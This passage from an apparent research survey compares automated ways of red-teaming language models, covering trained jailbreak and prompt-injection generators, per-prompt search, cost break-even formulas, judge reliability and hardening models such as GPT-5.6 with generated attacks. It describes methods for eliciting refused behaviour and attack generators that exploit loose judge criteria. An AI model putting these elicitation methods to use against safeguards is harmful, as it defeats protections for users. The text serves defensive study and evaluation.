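| Gemma, with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS | 4% | below 0.1% | 45% |

The curriculum had the highest average for every behaviour on every target. Burzyński and colleagues deliberately chose behaviours on which direct training was likely to fail, but they also gave direct training a head start by first teaching the direct-training generator not to refuse to write attacks.

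Success rates varied widely around the averages, both between behaviours and between runs. On Gemma without reasoning, the curriculum's success rates for the four behaviours ranged from 0.4% to 50%. For one behaviour, the average ASR@1 was 11.5%, which would give an ASR@32 of 98% if every run were equally good. The actual ASR@32 was 65%, because one of the three runs hardly ever succeeded. A tester looking for a rare behaviour should therefore train several generators before concluding that it cannot be elicited.

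Direct training did about as well as the curriculum on three of four other behaviours, none chosen for its rarity in GPT-OSS, with success rates of 86% to 91%. On the fourth, direct training never succeeded, while the curriculum reached 71%. The curriculum seems to matter only when direct training can't get started.

### Why the propensity bound did badly here

Most of the generators trained with the bound never learnt to do the task. The underlying model has safety training and often refused to write attack prompts. In 40 of 48 single-behaviour runs it kept refusing until the end of training, and none of those generators had a complete success. Removing the refusals beforehand helped in only one of three further runs, where the success rate was 8%. Larger groups of 256 prompts didn't help, though those runs had fewer updates.

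The strict definition of success also makes the bound look worse than it was, because a response had to meet all six criteria for practical detail. On GPT-OSS, the generators trained with the bound got a response that met at least one criterion 86% to 98% of the time for three of the four behaviours, but they almost never got one that met all six.

The reward may explain part of this. Burzyński and colleagues used a combined version from a second 2025 study, *Automatically Jailbreaking Frontier Language Models with Investigator Agents*:

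max{λS(y_q) + log p(y_q) − log q(y_q), λS(y_p)} − log 2,

where y_q comes from the proposal, y_p comes from the target, and λ sets the weight of the judge's score. The target's own response needs no correction, so it becomes useful as soon as the target starts to show the behaviour. The average of two positive numbers is at least half the larger one, so subtracting log 2 keeps the result a lower bound.

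The scores ran from −100 to 0 and λ was 1.1, so a refusal by the target gave about −110. Suppose the proposal writes a perfect answer of 2,000 tokens, and each token is on average 6% less probable under the target. The correction is then about −124, but the formula takes the larger number, −110, so the prompt gets no more reward than an ordinary failure. The reward could therefore become sparse again for long, detailed answers. A larger λ would lower this floor, but it would also give more weight to the judge's scores for the proposal's responses, and could reward prompts that work only on the proposal.

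This explanation fits the tuning results, although there is little data. For the one behaviour used to choose the settings, success was 20% at λ = 1.1, under 1% at 1.3, and zero at 0.9 and 1.5. Burzyński and colleagues then used λ = 1.1 for both targets, so the bound may have been badly tuned for some behaviours. Their results show that the bound is fragile when a generator trains on one rare behaviour, but they don't show that it must fail.

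### Several behaviours at once

The order changed when one generator trained on eight behaviours together. Burzyński and colleagues took 47 behaviours of the same general kind, chose eight at random for training and held out the other 39. Each behaviour had its own level in the curriculum, so easy ones could move on to harder versions of the target before the others. The table shows the average ASR@1 on the held-out behaviours over three runs.

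| Training method | Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| Curriculum | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| Propensity bound | 60.0% | 62.8% |

The second 2025 study trained on 48 behaviours together and suggested that such a mix can form a curriculum by itself. The generator learns from the easy behaviours first, and what it learns may also work on the hard ones. Suppose this raises the success rate on a hard behaviour from one prompt in 100,000 to one in 200. The chance that a group of 64 prompts contains a success then rises from 0.06% to 27%, and the generator begins to receive rewards for the hard behaviour too.

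GPT-OSS fits this account. It readily showed many of the behaviours, and direct training worked about as well as the curriculum. On Gemma, two of the three direct runs had almost no success, so a mix of behaviours doesn't help if the generator can't elicit any of them early in training.

Training on several behaviours also overcame the generator's refusals in every run that used the bound, and all of these runs reached an ASR@1 of at least 50%. Perhaps a single easy behaviour was enough to teach the generator to attempt the task, after which the bound could help with the rest. Burzyński and colleagues did not test this directly. The multi-behaviour runs also used 256 prompts per update instead of 64, which makes the comparison less controlled.

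It is less clear why the bound did better than the curriculum. One possible reason is that the bound refers to the original target from the start, while the curriculum spends some of its fixed number of updates on easier versions. That leaves fewer updates for the prompts that matter in the final test.

The results for GPT-OSS are weaker evidence about rare behaviours, because a generator without this training could already elicit many of them. Gemma is the better test, and 60% on held-out behaviours is a strong result. But the held-out behaviours differed from the training behaviours mainly in subject, so a prompt that works for one may well work for another with a few words changed. This is more likely because, in the single-behaviour experiments, separate generators arrived at similar strategies for different subjects.

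### Goals of a different kind

Padmakumar and colleagues set a harder test, using goals from garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities. Most of the 15 training goals concerned offensive language, such as insults, threats and profanity. The six held-out goals all concerned code or terminal output, including malware, control codes that can interfere with a user's terminal, and programs that import nonexistent software packages.

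Three of the six goals are to make the target refer to invented packages, with one goal for each of three programming languages. These goals require the target to make a mistake rather than comply with a request it should refuse, so a generator that has learnt only how to get past refusals would gain little.

The user states each goal in a sentence. The model that supplies the examples and disguises is much larger than the generator. For each training goal, it also writes five yes-or-no questions for the judge. A prompt earns 1 if it succeeds, 0 if it fails and −0.2 if the output is badly formatted. For a new goal, the larger model writes new examples and disguises, and the generator needs no further training. The larger model therefore does part of the adapting.

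Training raised the average success rate of the generator, Qwen3-8B, from 34% to 85% on the training goals, but only from 21% to 29% on the held-out goals. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 38% on the held-out goals. A tester with a new goal would not have known to choose that version, because the first version had done better on the validation data.

The gain on held-out goals was small partly because the judge changed. During training a language model answered the yes-or-no questions, whereas the held-out tests used garak's detectors, programs that look for particular patterns. For some goals every generator scored zero because the expanded instructions no longer matched what the detector looked for. The malware detector also missed code in some programming languages, but it could count harmless code as a success when the target had refused the actual request.

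Longer training may also have hurt performance on new goals. Success on the training goals was highest after three passes through the data, but success on some held-out goals peaked earlier, and Padmakumar and colleagues suspect overfitting after the first pass. Someone who wants a generator for new behaviours should therefore keep a few different behaviours out of the training data and use them to decide when to stop training.

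Variety during training may also help. In one run, a diversity reward slightly lowered success on the training goals but raised it on the held-out goals. This could be because a generator with several strategies is more likely to have one that suits a new goal, but a single run is weak evidence.

### What carries over to another target

A tester can use the propensity bound only if the target's probabilities are available for text that another model wrote. Building the easier versions for the curriculum requires access to the target's weights. Developers have both kinds of access to their own models. An outsider testing a closed model has to either train directly on the judge's verdicts, and so face the sparse reward problem again, or train against an open model and hope that the prompts transfer.

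Li and colleagues found that transfer between companies' models was poor. Padmakumar and colleagues found that it was uneven when they trained generators against Qwen3-8B, Gemma 3 12B and Mixtral 8x22B and tested them on Qwen and Gemma. On the training goals, generators trained against other targets transferred less well to Gemma than to Qwen. This pattern did not appear on the held-out goals.

The second 2025 study also considered rewards pooled from several targets. Suppose one prompt works 90% of the time on one target and never on three others, while another works 40% of the time on all four. Training against that one target favours the first prompt, but the second has the higher average across all four (40% against 22.5%). Pooling therefore favours prompts that don't depend on one model's quirks, but it can't help if the early prompts fail on every target.

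### How far the judge can be trusted

When a behaviour is rare, false positives can easily outnumber real successes. The generator then gets most of its first rewards from false positives, and training makes them more common. Using an easier version of the target reduces this risk early in training because real successes are common.

Chowdhury and colleagues found that searches exploited gaps in their written criteria, especially for behaviours that were hard to elicit. For example, their first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as a harmful recommendation. They had people label the transcripts a search had found, then revised the criteria until the judge's verdicts consistently matched the labels. This is more useful than checking a judge on random responses, because the search concentrates on the cases the judge gets wrong.

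Padmakumar and colleagues had a similar problem in an early experiment with one goal at a time. The malware detector checked only whether a response contained code, so the generator learnt to ask for vaguely described scripts. They found little of this when they trained a generator on many goals and gave the judge detailed questions.

Burzyński and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, by having five other models score 1,024 responses from the single-behaviour curriculum experiments. The other models agreed with the original verdict of success or failure on 78% to 90% of responses. A second run of GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the first on only 93%.

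The smallest success rates are therefore very uncertain. On Gemma without reasoning, the 0.4% for one behaviour is three successes in 768 attempts, and with reasoning another behaviour had only two successes. A few lenient verdicts could account for all of these. The success rates of 34% and 50% for the easiest of the four behaviours are much more reliable.

Most of the five other judges accepted more of Gemma's responses than the original judge did, so the Gemma figures are probably conservative. All five accepted fewer of GPT-OSS's responses. GPT-OSS was also the original judge, and it may have favoured its own answers. The difference between 54% and 63% for GPT-OSS in the multi-behaviour experiment is small enough that another judge might change the ranking. On Gemma, the gap between direct training and either alternative is large enough that another judge is unlikely to do so.

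## Which approach finds more for the same cost?

Whether training a generator takes fewer resources than searching afresh each time depends on how many behaviours the tester has and which resources they count. Training requires computation and the responses and verdicts the generator learns from, and failed runs add to the total. Testing then requires calls to the target and the judge. People also spend time writing criteria, listing attack types, tuning settings and checking verdicts. A method can need little computation but many target calls, so the ranking can depend on how much each resource costs the tester.

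### When training pays for itself

Let F be the cost of training, g the cost of testing one behaviour with the finished generator, and s the cost of one search. For n behaviours the generator costs F + ng and search costs ns. The two are equal at

n = F / (s − g).

Suppose training the generator costs $200, and each behaviour costs another $0.05 with the generator or $1.05 with search. The generator saves $1 per behaviour, so it breaks even at 200 behaviours. For 50 behaviours, the generator costs $202.50 in total and search costs $52.50. For 1,000, the generator costs $250 and search costs $1,050.

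The generator breaks even sooner if a tester wants several prompts per behaviour. If ten prompts require ten searches, the generator saves $10 per behaviour and breaks even at 20 behaviours. This assumes its ten prompts are as useful as those from ten searches, which may not be true if training has made its prompts less varied.

The formula also applies only if both methods always succeed. Suppose the generator succeeds for a share p of behaviours and the tester searches for the rest. Each behaviour then costs g + (1 − p)s, so the saving is ps − g. With p = 0.5, the generator in the example saves $0.475 per behaviour and breaks even at about 420 behaviours. If p is below about 5%, the generator never breaks even. The true saving is probably smaller, because the behaviours a generator can elicit tend to be easy ones that a search would also find cheaply.

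When Burzyński and colleagues trained a separate generator for each behaviour, they could spread the training compute only over further prompts for that behaviour. This kind of training is closer to a compute-intensive search than to amortisation.

### Paying again for a new target

If a tester has to retrain the generator in the example from scratch for every target, it must cover 200 behaviours on each one. If it works unchanged on five targets, 40 behaviours per target are enough. If it needs $40 of further training for each of the last four, the total training cost rises to $360 and it must cover 72 behaviours per target.

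In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trained attacker could be reused on new targets. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to write prompt injections against three OpenAI models in turn, each harder to attack than the last. Unlike Burzyński and colleagues, who weakened copies of one target, they needed only the targets' responses. They then tried the attacker on six other models. At least one of ten prompts succeeded in 22% to 95% of test cases, depending on the model. Without training, the same attacker succeeded in 0.2% of cases against one of the six models and never against the other five.

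Further training against one of these models, Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, raised the attacker's ASR@10 from 35.5% to 82.3%. At the prices in the example, an increase of this size would save another $0.49 per behaviour in avoided searches. If the further training cost a third of the original $200, it would pay for itself after about 136 behaviours. It also raised ASR@10 against the next version, Muse-Spark-1.3, from 22.0% to 73.9%, so a tester could spread the cost over both versions.

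The comparison should also count failed training runs. When Yin and colleagues began with GPT-4o-mini, the attacker's ASR@10 against the next model was 1.4%, compared with 87.5% when they began with GPT-5-nano. They recommend freezing the attacker before each stage and checking whether it ever succeeds against the next target. This check uses far fewer resources than a failed stage.

### Generators trained on what search finds

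Some methods use search to produce training data for a generator. Liao and Sun (2024) observed in *AmpleGCG* that GCG discards many suffixes that work. GCG selects the suffix with the lowest loss, but a suffix with a low total loss can still have a high loss on the first token of the response, where the target often begins a refusal. Keeping every candidate raised the success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat from 20% to 77% of 30 requests. They then trained a generator on the successful suffixes for 318 requests.

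The generator took six minutes to write 200 suffixes for each of 100 new requests, and at least one suffix worked for 99% of the requests. Running a separate GCG search for each request took 122 hours and succeeded for 1% of them, or 16% when Liao and Sun kept every candidate suffix. But the six minutes don't include the searches that produced the generator's training data. At the same speed, searching for the 445 requests Liao and Sun started with would take about 540 hours. The test also favoured the generator because GCG had already failed on 56 of the 100 requests.

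Training a generator on the results of m searches costs at least ms, where s is the cost of one search, so the generator cannot break even with per-prompt search until it has handled about m more behaviours. If the tester needed those m results anyway, the only extra cost is fine-tuning.

A shorter search did almost as well. Liao and Sun ran GCG once on 25 requests together and kept the best suffix from each step. This took six hours and produced 257 suffixes. For 94% of the test requests, at least one of those suffixes worked. The generator reached 99%, but the improvement is hardly worth hundreds of hours of searching unless the tester has many more requests.

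*AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) alternates between search and training. The search builds a readable suffix token by token. The generator proposes candidates for each token, and the search favours those that make the wanted response more probable. The generator then trains on the finished suffixes, which improves the candidates it proposes in the next round. For each new token, the search tests 48 candidates per suffix, compared with about 2,000 for AutoDAN, an earlier search for readable suffixes.

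Training the generator took an average of 16 hours and 12 minutes on two GPUs for targets with seven billion parameters. The generator then needed one or two seconds per prompt, while earlier methods searched for about 21 to 23 minutes per prompt. The paper's headline speed-up of 800 times excludes training. With training included, the generator matches the searches in total GPU time after 42 to 47 prompts if the searches also used two GPUs, or after about twice as many if they used one. For 100 prompts, it would need roughly half as much GPU time as the searches if they used two GPUs, and about the same if they used one.

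The choice of search method matters even more. In *Cascade*, a 2026 paper on attacking systems that combine several AI components, GCG took an average of 123 minutes per prompt on four GPUs, so four such searches would use about as much GPU time as training AdvPrompter. PAIR took only 34 seconds per success on Vicuna-13B. Training AdvPrompter against a target of that size took 20 hours, so it would save time over PAIR only after more than 2,000 behaviours. These times come from different hardware and targets, but they show that a claim of being "faster than search" is hard to interpret without knowing which search method was used.

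The generator also succeeded less often per prompt. On Vicuna-7B, one prompt per request worked for 33% of new requests and at least one of ten worked for 88%, while separate GCG searches worked for 99% of the training requests. On Llama 2 7B Chat, ten prompts per request worked for only 8%. Paulus and colleagues raised this to 46% by first training the generator on suffixes found against another model, while separate GCG searches reached 24%. The generator made up for its weaker individual prompts because repeated attempts took little compute.

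Using the trained generator to propose candidates for new AutoDAN searches also made them about ten times faster, with similar or better success. A tester who wants to adapt prompts to each behaviour can therefore still benefit from a generator.

Later work has continued to develop both approaches. *AutoPrompt* (2025), unrelated to the older method of that name, alternates search and fine-tuning to attack models that produce images. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) avoids training a generator by using an existing diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text in any order. The tester fixes the response and the model fills in a prompt. This approximates the posterior that Li and colleagues train their generator to match.

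With 100 prompts per behaviour, the method succeeded for 53% of behaviours on ChatGPT-5, compared with 13% for Best-of-N. On open models it used 2,000 prompts for each of 100 behaviours, or 200,000 responses per target. The paper's compute comparison leaves out the cost of producing those responses, which could be most of the total cost for a tester who pays for each one.

### Sweeping a taxonomy against trained attackers

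The closest comparison of the approaches is Damianakis and Psounis's evaluation of AutoPI, which searches for prompt injections without training. AutoPI uses a taxonomy of six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Each scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. AutoPI first tries a fixed injection, called the seed. A language model then writes one injection for each sub-technique. If these fail, a judge diagnoses each failure and the model writes three variants of each injection. AutoPI stops at the first success and makes at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts. Another version ignores the taxonomy and rewrites the seed up to 600 times.

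The main test compared AutoPI with three other attackers on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks with 949 scenarios. The target was the open model Qwen3.6-35B. Yin and colleagues' attacker learned by reinforcement learning, PIMiner builds a library of strategies in advance, and AutoDojo uses a language model to improve injections during the attack. AutoDojo doesn't support the largest of the four groups of tasks, so the table also gives attack success rates for the other three groups. Success rates are calculated per scenario.

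| Attacker | Preparation | ASR, all groups | ASR, three groups | Techniques covered | GPU-seconds per attempt, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, taxonomy sweep | None | 42.9% | 73.6% | 31 of 34 | 0.6 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the seed | None | 68.2% | 86.9% | 20 | 0.6 |
| Yin and colleagues | About 78 GPU-hours | 84.1% | 96.9% | 21 | At least 4.7 |
| PIMiner | About 2 GPU-hours | 57.3% | 81.7% | 22 | 14.5 |
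| AutoDojo | None | – | 62.2% | 21 | 2.9 |

The success rates are for budgets based on the sweep's total computation, about 51 GPU-hours. However, rewriting the seed used only three quarters of its budget, and AutoDojo used about three times its budget. The coverage figures come from a separate test, in which the sweep covered 91% of the techniques and none of the three competing methods covered more than 65%, even though they made more attempts than an equal budget would allow.

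The trained attacker had the highest success rate by a wide margin. AutoPI's best success rate came from the version that doesn't use the taxonomy, so the sweep increased coverage but lowered the success rate. The sweep also depended less on a good seed. On IPI Arena, a smaller benchmark where the seed never worked, the sweep succeeded in 14 of 41 scenarios and rewriting the seed succeeded in 12, with the same maximum number of attempts.

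A tester who wants many successes would choose the trained attacker, and one who wants many techniques would choose the sweep. At equal compute, the sweep used about 7.5 GPU-minutes for each scenario with a success, and the trained attacker used about 3.8. But the sweep used about 1.6 GPU-hours per technique covered, while the trained attacker used about 2.3 in the longer test, even with its training left out. A shorter run might have found most of the same techniques with less compute.

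Whether the budgets are equal depends on how the training time is counted. Damianakis and Psounis spread the 78 GPU-hours of training over about 99,000 attempts on two benchmarks, so the trained attacker's budget of 41 attempts per scenario includes only about 30 of those hours. Training it for this benchmark alone would use more than the entire 51 GPU-hour budget before the first attempt. If someone downloaded it already trained, the same budget would allow 100 attempts per scenario, and with that many it succeeded in 87.4% of scenarios.

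Leaving out training, the attacker used about 19 GPU-hours on the benchmark, making 41 attempts per scenario, while rewriting the seed used about 38. By the break-even formula, this saving would offset the 78 hours of training after about 3,900 scenarios, roughly four times the size of the benchmark. A tester who valued the attacker's higher success rate would need fewer scenarios to justify the training. The 78 hours is an estimate from one measured stage of training with a local target. The released attacker was trained against paid models at an unreported cost.

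Counting target calls gives almost the opposite ranking. The sweep called the target about 305,000 times. The trained attacker made about 39,000 calls at 41 attempts per scenario, plus an estimated 90,000 during training. PIMiner needed at most 31,000, including those for building its library, because its attacker writes about ten thousand tokens per attempt. PIMiner has the highest GPU cost per attempt but used the fewest target calls, so it could be the cheapest method against an expensive commercial model.

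The results for such a model, Claude Haiku 5.5, are too few to settle this. AutoPI succeeded in six of 97 scenarios, PIMiner and the trained attacker in five each, and the seed alone in four. The paper reports this as a success rate 20% to 50% higher for AutoPI than for its rivals. The researchers did not equalise costs for this target. The sweep could make up to 529 attempts per scenario, and the trained attacker could make 100.

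### How much of the coverage lead is circular

The coverage comparison favours AutoPI because the same taxonomy guides its search and scores the results. AutoPI has instructions to try every technique in the taxonomy, and its rivals get no credit for techniques outside it. Damianakis and Psounis reduced this problem by hiding from the labelling model which attacker wrote each injection and which sub-technique AutoPI had requested. The model found the requested sub-technique in 73% of the sweep's successful injections, so its labels don't simply match the instructions in every case.

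Another comparison used equal numbers of successes. With 98 successes each, the sweep covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and the trained attacker 16.5. The sweep's lead over PIMiner was much smaller than in the main results. It was wider on the scenarios where the seed had failed. With 132 successes each, the sweep covered 26.0 techniques there and PIMiner 20.8.

On those harder scenarios, the sweep's injections were also the most varied by embedding distance and Vendi score, which don't use the taxonomy. But its successful injections had a median length of 31 words, compared with 112 for PIMiner's and 219 for the trained attacker's. Tava found that longer prompts tend to have more similar embeddings, so length may explain part of the sweep's lead on these two measures. The sweep probably finds more kinds of injection, but its advantage is smaller than the gap between 91% and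 65%.

### Rules for a fair comparison

HarmBench (Mazeika et al., 2024) gave researchers a standard framework for comparing automated attacks. Its results influenced later experiments. For example, Liao and Sun chose a genetic search, also called AutoDAN, for comparison because HarmBench had ranked it second to GCG. But as *Fair ASR* (2026) points out, using the same requests and judge doesn't give every method the same resources. Many evaluations still keep each attack's original settings.

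Researchers disagree about what to hold equal when comparing attacks. *Fair ASR* gives each black-box attack the same number of target calls. It argues that adding up all computation hides the different limits a tester faces, and that outsiders usually can't measure the computation inside a closed model. However, a limit on target calls would count neither PIMiner's long planning nor a generator's training. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) keeps the original settings and plots success against tokens per query. PAIR has a high success rate but uses many tokens, and several other attacks achieve competitive rates with far fewer.

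A paper comparing the two approaches should report each cost separately so that readers can apply their own prices. The training cost should include failed runs and any searches that supplied the training data, and the paper should state how many behaviours or attempts that cost is spread over. It should also report success rates at several budgets, since the ranking of the approaches can change with the number of attempts.

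A comparison should also let each method choose how to divide its computation between improving prompts and sampling responses. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) counts both, and found that existing attacks elicited more harmful answers with less computation when they sampled more responses. A comparison that fixes one response per prompt can therefore make a method look worse than it is.

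Every method should follow the same stopping rule. AutoPI stopped at its first success in each scenario, but in the longer test Yin and colleagues' attacker used all 100 of its attempts even after one had worked, so it used more than it needed for a first success. Test behaviours should also be new to all the trained methods, and researchers shouldn't select them because one method has failed on them. Liao and Sun selected over half of theirs this way.

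An ordinary language model instructed to write varied prompts is a cheap baseline that any trained generator should have to beat. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an auditing agent try to identify hidden behaviours in 56 specially trained models. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access, and in 52% to 58% with tools that had another model write many different prompts. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Every run had the same limit on the agent's own tokens, but the tools' output didn't count towards it, so the runs with tools may have cost more. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test a trained prompt generator.

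### Choosing an approach, and what nobody has compared

Per-prompt search is the better choice for a handful of behaviours, for a target that will soon change, or for one behaviour important enough to justify the whole budget. It also doesn't require the tester to estimate how much testing lies ahead. A generator becomes worthwhile when the tester has hundreds or thousands of behaviours, wants many prompts for each, or can reuse the generator on similar targets. It also has an advantage when the target allows few attempts. In the AutoPI experiments, the trained attacker's first attempt succeeded in 42.6% of scenarios, compared with 10.4% for the seed.

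A taxonomy sweep suits a tester who can easily make many target calls and wants to know which listed techniques still work. A tester can also run it after another search. Adding the sweep to the version that rewrites the seed raised the success rate only from 68.2% to 70.6%, but it raised coverage from 20 techniques to 32 and took a little over twice the computation.

No published study appears to compare a generator like Li and colleagues', which accepts any string or written criterion, with a strong per-prompt search at equal cost on the same target. The AutoPI results may not carry over to misconceptions, unusual personality traits or very rare behaviours, because they are about prompt injection, where the attacker's goals vary but every success involves following a hidden instruction. The costs also leave out the work of writing the taxonomy and designing the training stages.

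The most useful missing experiment would compare the methods across several model releases from one developer. Researchers would give each method the same annual budget for retraining or search, as needed, and count the behaviours and strategies it found in each release. This would show how long a generator remains useful, which is currently an assumption in the break-even calculation.

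## What the prompts are worth for hardening models and estimating risk

A developer can use prompts that elicit misbehavior to train a model to resist them, or to estimate how often the model will misbehave once people use it. Hardening requires prompts that expose weaknesses the model still has, even if no user would ever send them. A risk estimate requires prompts in the proportions that users will send them, or a correction for the difference, so a set that is excellent for one purpose can be misleading for the other.

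### Hardening GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red

GPT-Red is the largest published example of training a model on generated attacks. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and its defenders learn at the same time. Most of the training was on prompt injection.

Each round starts with an ordinary task for one of the defenders, such as searching the web or editing code. The training program picks a point where outside text enters the task and gives the attacker a goal. The attacker can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. Automated checks then reject any attack that alters something a real attacker couldn't reach, and a rejected attack earns nothing. Otherwise, the defender continues the task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one only if it resists the attack and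 completes the original task, because otherwise it could become robust by refusing to work.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders, including some that were very robust to different kinds of attack, so that no single strategy would work on all of them. To test the idea, they trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed models and replayed the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. Many attacks failed to transfer, which suggests the attacker had learnt to look for each model's own weaknesses. They judged the variety of the finished attacker's output by reading it and published no coverage figure.

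OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026). Part of this gap comes from GPT-Red's ability to test drafts on the target. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, with no training as an attacker, roughly matched the human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and did much better once it could query the target. Attack training improved results further, most clearly on hard tasks. In a separate test of ten data-theft scenarios, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the rest.

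OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection, where the attack is in the user's own message, GPT-5.6 Sol had a sixth as many failures as the best production model from four months earlier. OpenAI reports that general abilities did not suffer, and tests for unnecessary refusals found no sign that the model had become robust by doing less.

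To test whether the training generalised, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area and all the coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out set, and 89% in the set where it did best. This is a demanding test of new tasks and stronger attacks, but nearly all the attacks came from the same attacker.

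The comparison between product releases can't show how much of the improvement was due to GPT-Red, because GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in other ways and some of those models had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. A smaller controlled experiment gives better evidence. Wallace and colleagues trained separate defenders against three kinds of attacker: an ordinary language model instructed to attack, the same kind of model with the ability to test drafts, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defenders facing the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust on held-out tests.

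### What is left to people

GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks, images and ordinary jailbreaks. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), OpenAI will keep using human testers for multi-turn attacks and images. Automated methods have been weak at multi-turn attacks before. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) found that people who could hold a conversation with the target had success rates 19% to 65% higher than a set of automated attacks combined. Models and attackers have both changed a great deal since then, so the size of that gap is out of date.

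People also decide what to look for. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that an automation framework cannot choose which flaws to test for. In GPT-Red's training, the researchers supplied the kinds of goal and the places where an attack could enter. Wallace and colleagues say their comparison with human red-teamers doesn't show that GPT-Red is better in every respect, since people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it misses.

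### Whether robustness carries over to other attackers

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This is weak evidence of how well the model resists other attackers, because GPT-Red finished training before GPT-5.6 was trained on its attacks. GPT-Red can still adapt a draft to the new model's responses, but it hasn't been trained on those responses to learn new strategies.

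The published tests of GPT-5.6 against attacks from other sources replayed recorded attacks. In the largest test, every human attack from the competition failed except one that the grader had wrongly marked as a success. But people wrote those attacks for older models and could not revise them. Damianakis and Psounis replayed their own successful injections against three defences, and between 2.6% and 8.3% worked again. They treat these rates as a lower bound on what an adapting attacker would achieve, and the same caution applies to the GPT-5.6 results.

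Training a model on generated attacks can make it more vulnerable to attacks it hasn't seen. In a small experiment, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a mixture of fixed attacks and attacks from a generator trained with reinforcement learning. The generator's attacks clustered around two templates. After fine-tuning, the success rate of one unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

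The same training helped against unseen attacks on average, as the table shows. The adaptive attack in the last column is a genetic search that revises its injections based on earlier results.

| Model | Unseen fixed attacks | Adaptive attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Trained on attacks | 19.6% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| The same, with reasoning about the user's task | 4.2% | 27.5% | 54.6% |

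Hardening the model against the narrow attacks therefore gave some general protection, but one family of attacks became slightly more effective. That rise of five percentage points could be due to chance, since the test set had at most 420 cases and the comparison involved one small model. The larger drawback was that the hardened model completed fewer ordinary tasks.

The last row is for a model trained to check whether its next action follows from what the user asked. This training reduced the success of unseen attacks much more than training on attacks alone did. How the target learns to respond to an attack can matter as much as which attacks it sees.

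He and colleagues also tested whether a generator that produces more varied attacks is more useful for hardening models. A language model described the strategy behind each attack, and the generator earned extra reward for strategies not already covered by a growing dictionary of earlier ones. They divided the generator's training into five phases and used the attacks from each to harden a fresh model. Between the first phase and the last, the success rate of an unseen attack family against these models fell from 50% to 20% with the extra reward and rose from 20% to 25% without it. The trends favour variety, but the run without the extra reward started at 20%, where the other run finished, so the experiment does not establish a large advantage.

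Other evidence also suggests that hardening depends heavily on which attacks are used in training. Damianakis and Psounis cite research on jailbreaks in which models became more robust to unseen attacks as their training covered more distinct skills, with the amount of data held constant. They also cite an Anthropic system card about a model that learnt to recognise injections in the output of its tools. In early versions, this training made the model more likely to follow instructions in text that a user had pasted.

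Fixed tests can hide such problems. He et al. tested seven existing defences on Qwen3-4B, first against fixed attacks and then against attacks that adapted to each defence. Each defence's highest attack success rate averaged 21.7% under the fixed attacks and 41.8% under the adaptive ones. Their own method, which combines reasoning with varied attacks and reinforcement learning, kept the success rate of all six adaptive attacks below 10%. It still needs to be tested against attacks designed after its publication.

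A developer should therefore hold out a whole attacker as well as individual prompts. The most informative check is to take a generator that was not used in the hardening, train it against the hardened model, and see what it finds. Replaying one method's prompts on a model hardened against another method's, as Yun and colleagues did for *Active Attacks*, takes less compute, but the attacker can't adapt to the hardened model.

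### Forecasting the worst case at larger scale

Risk depends on how many prompts a model will receive. A developer might test 1,000 prompts and see no failure, then release the model to users who send a million. In 2025, Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for forecasting failures at the larger scale. It uses elicitation probabilities, which are informative even when no response has shown the behaviour.

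They distinguish three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of prompt i. Aggregate risk can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. With 100,000 prompts that each elicit the behaviour one time in 50,000, the chance of at least one failure is 86%.

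To forecast these quantities, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls in a straight line:

log(share above ψ) = b − aψ.

Extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in random samples, gives reasons to expect this shape for many distributions. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. Among n prompts, the highest score should be near the point that a share of 1/n exceed, which is

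ψₙ = (log n + b) / a.

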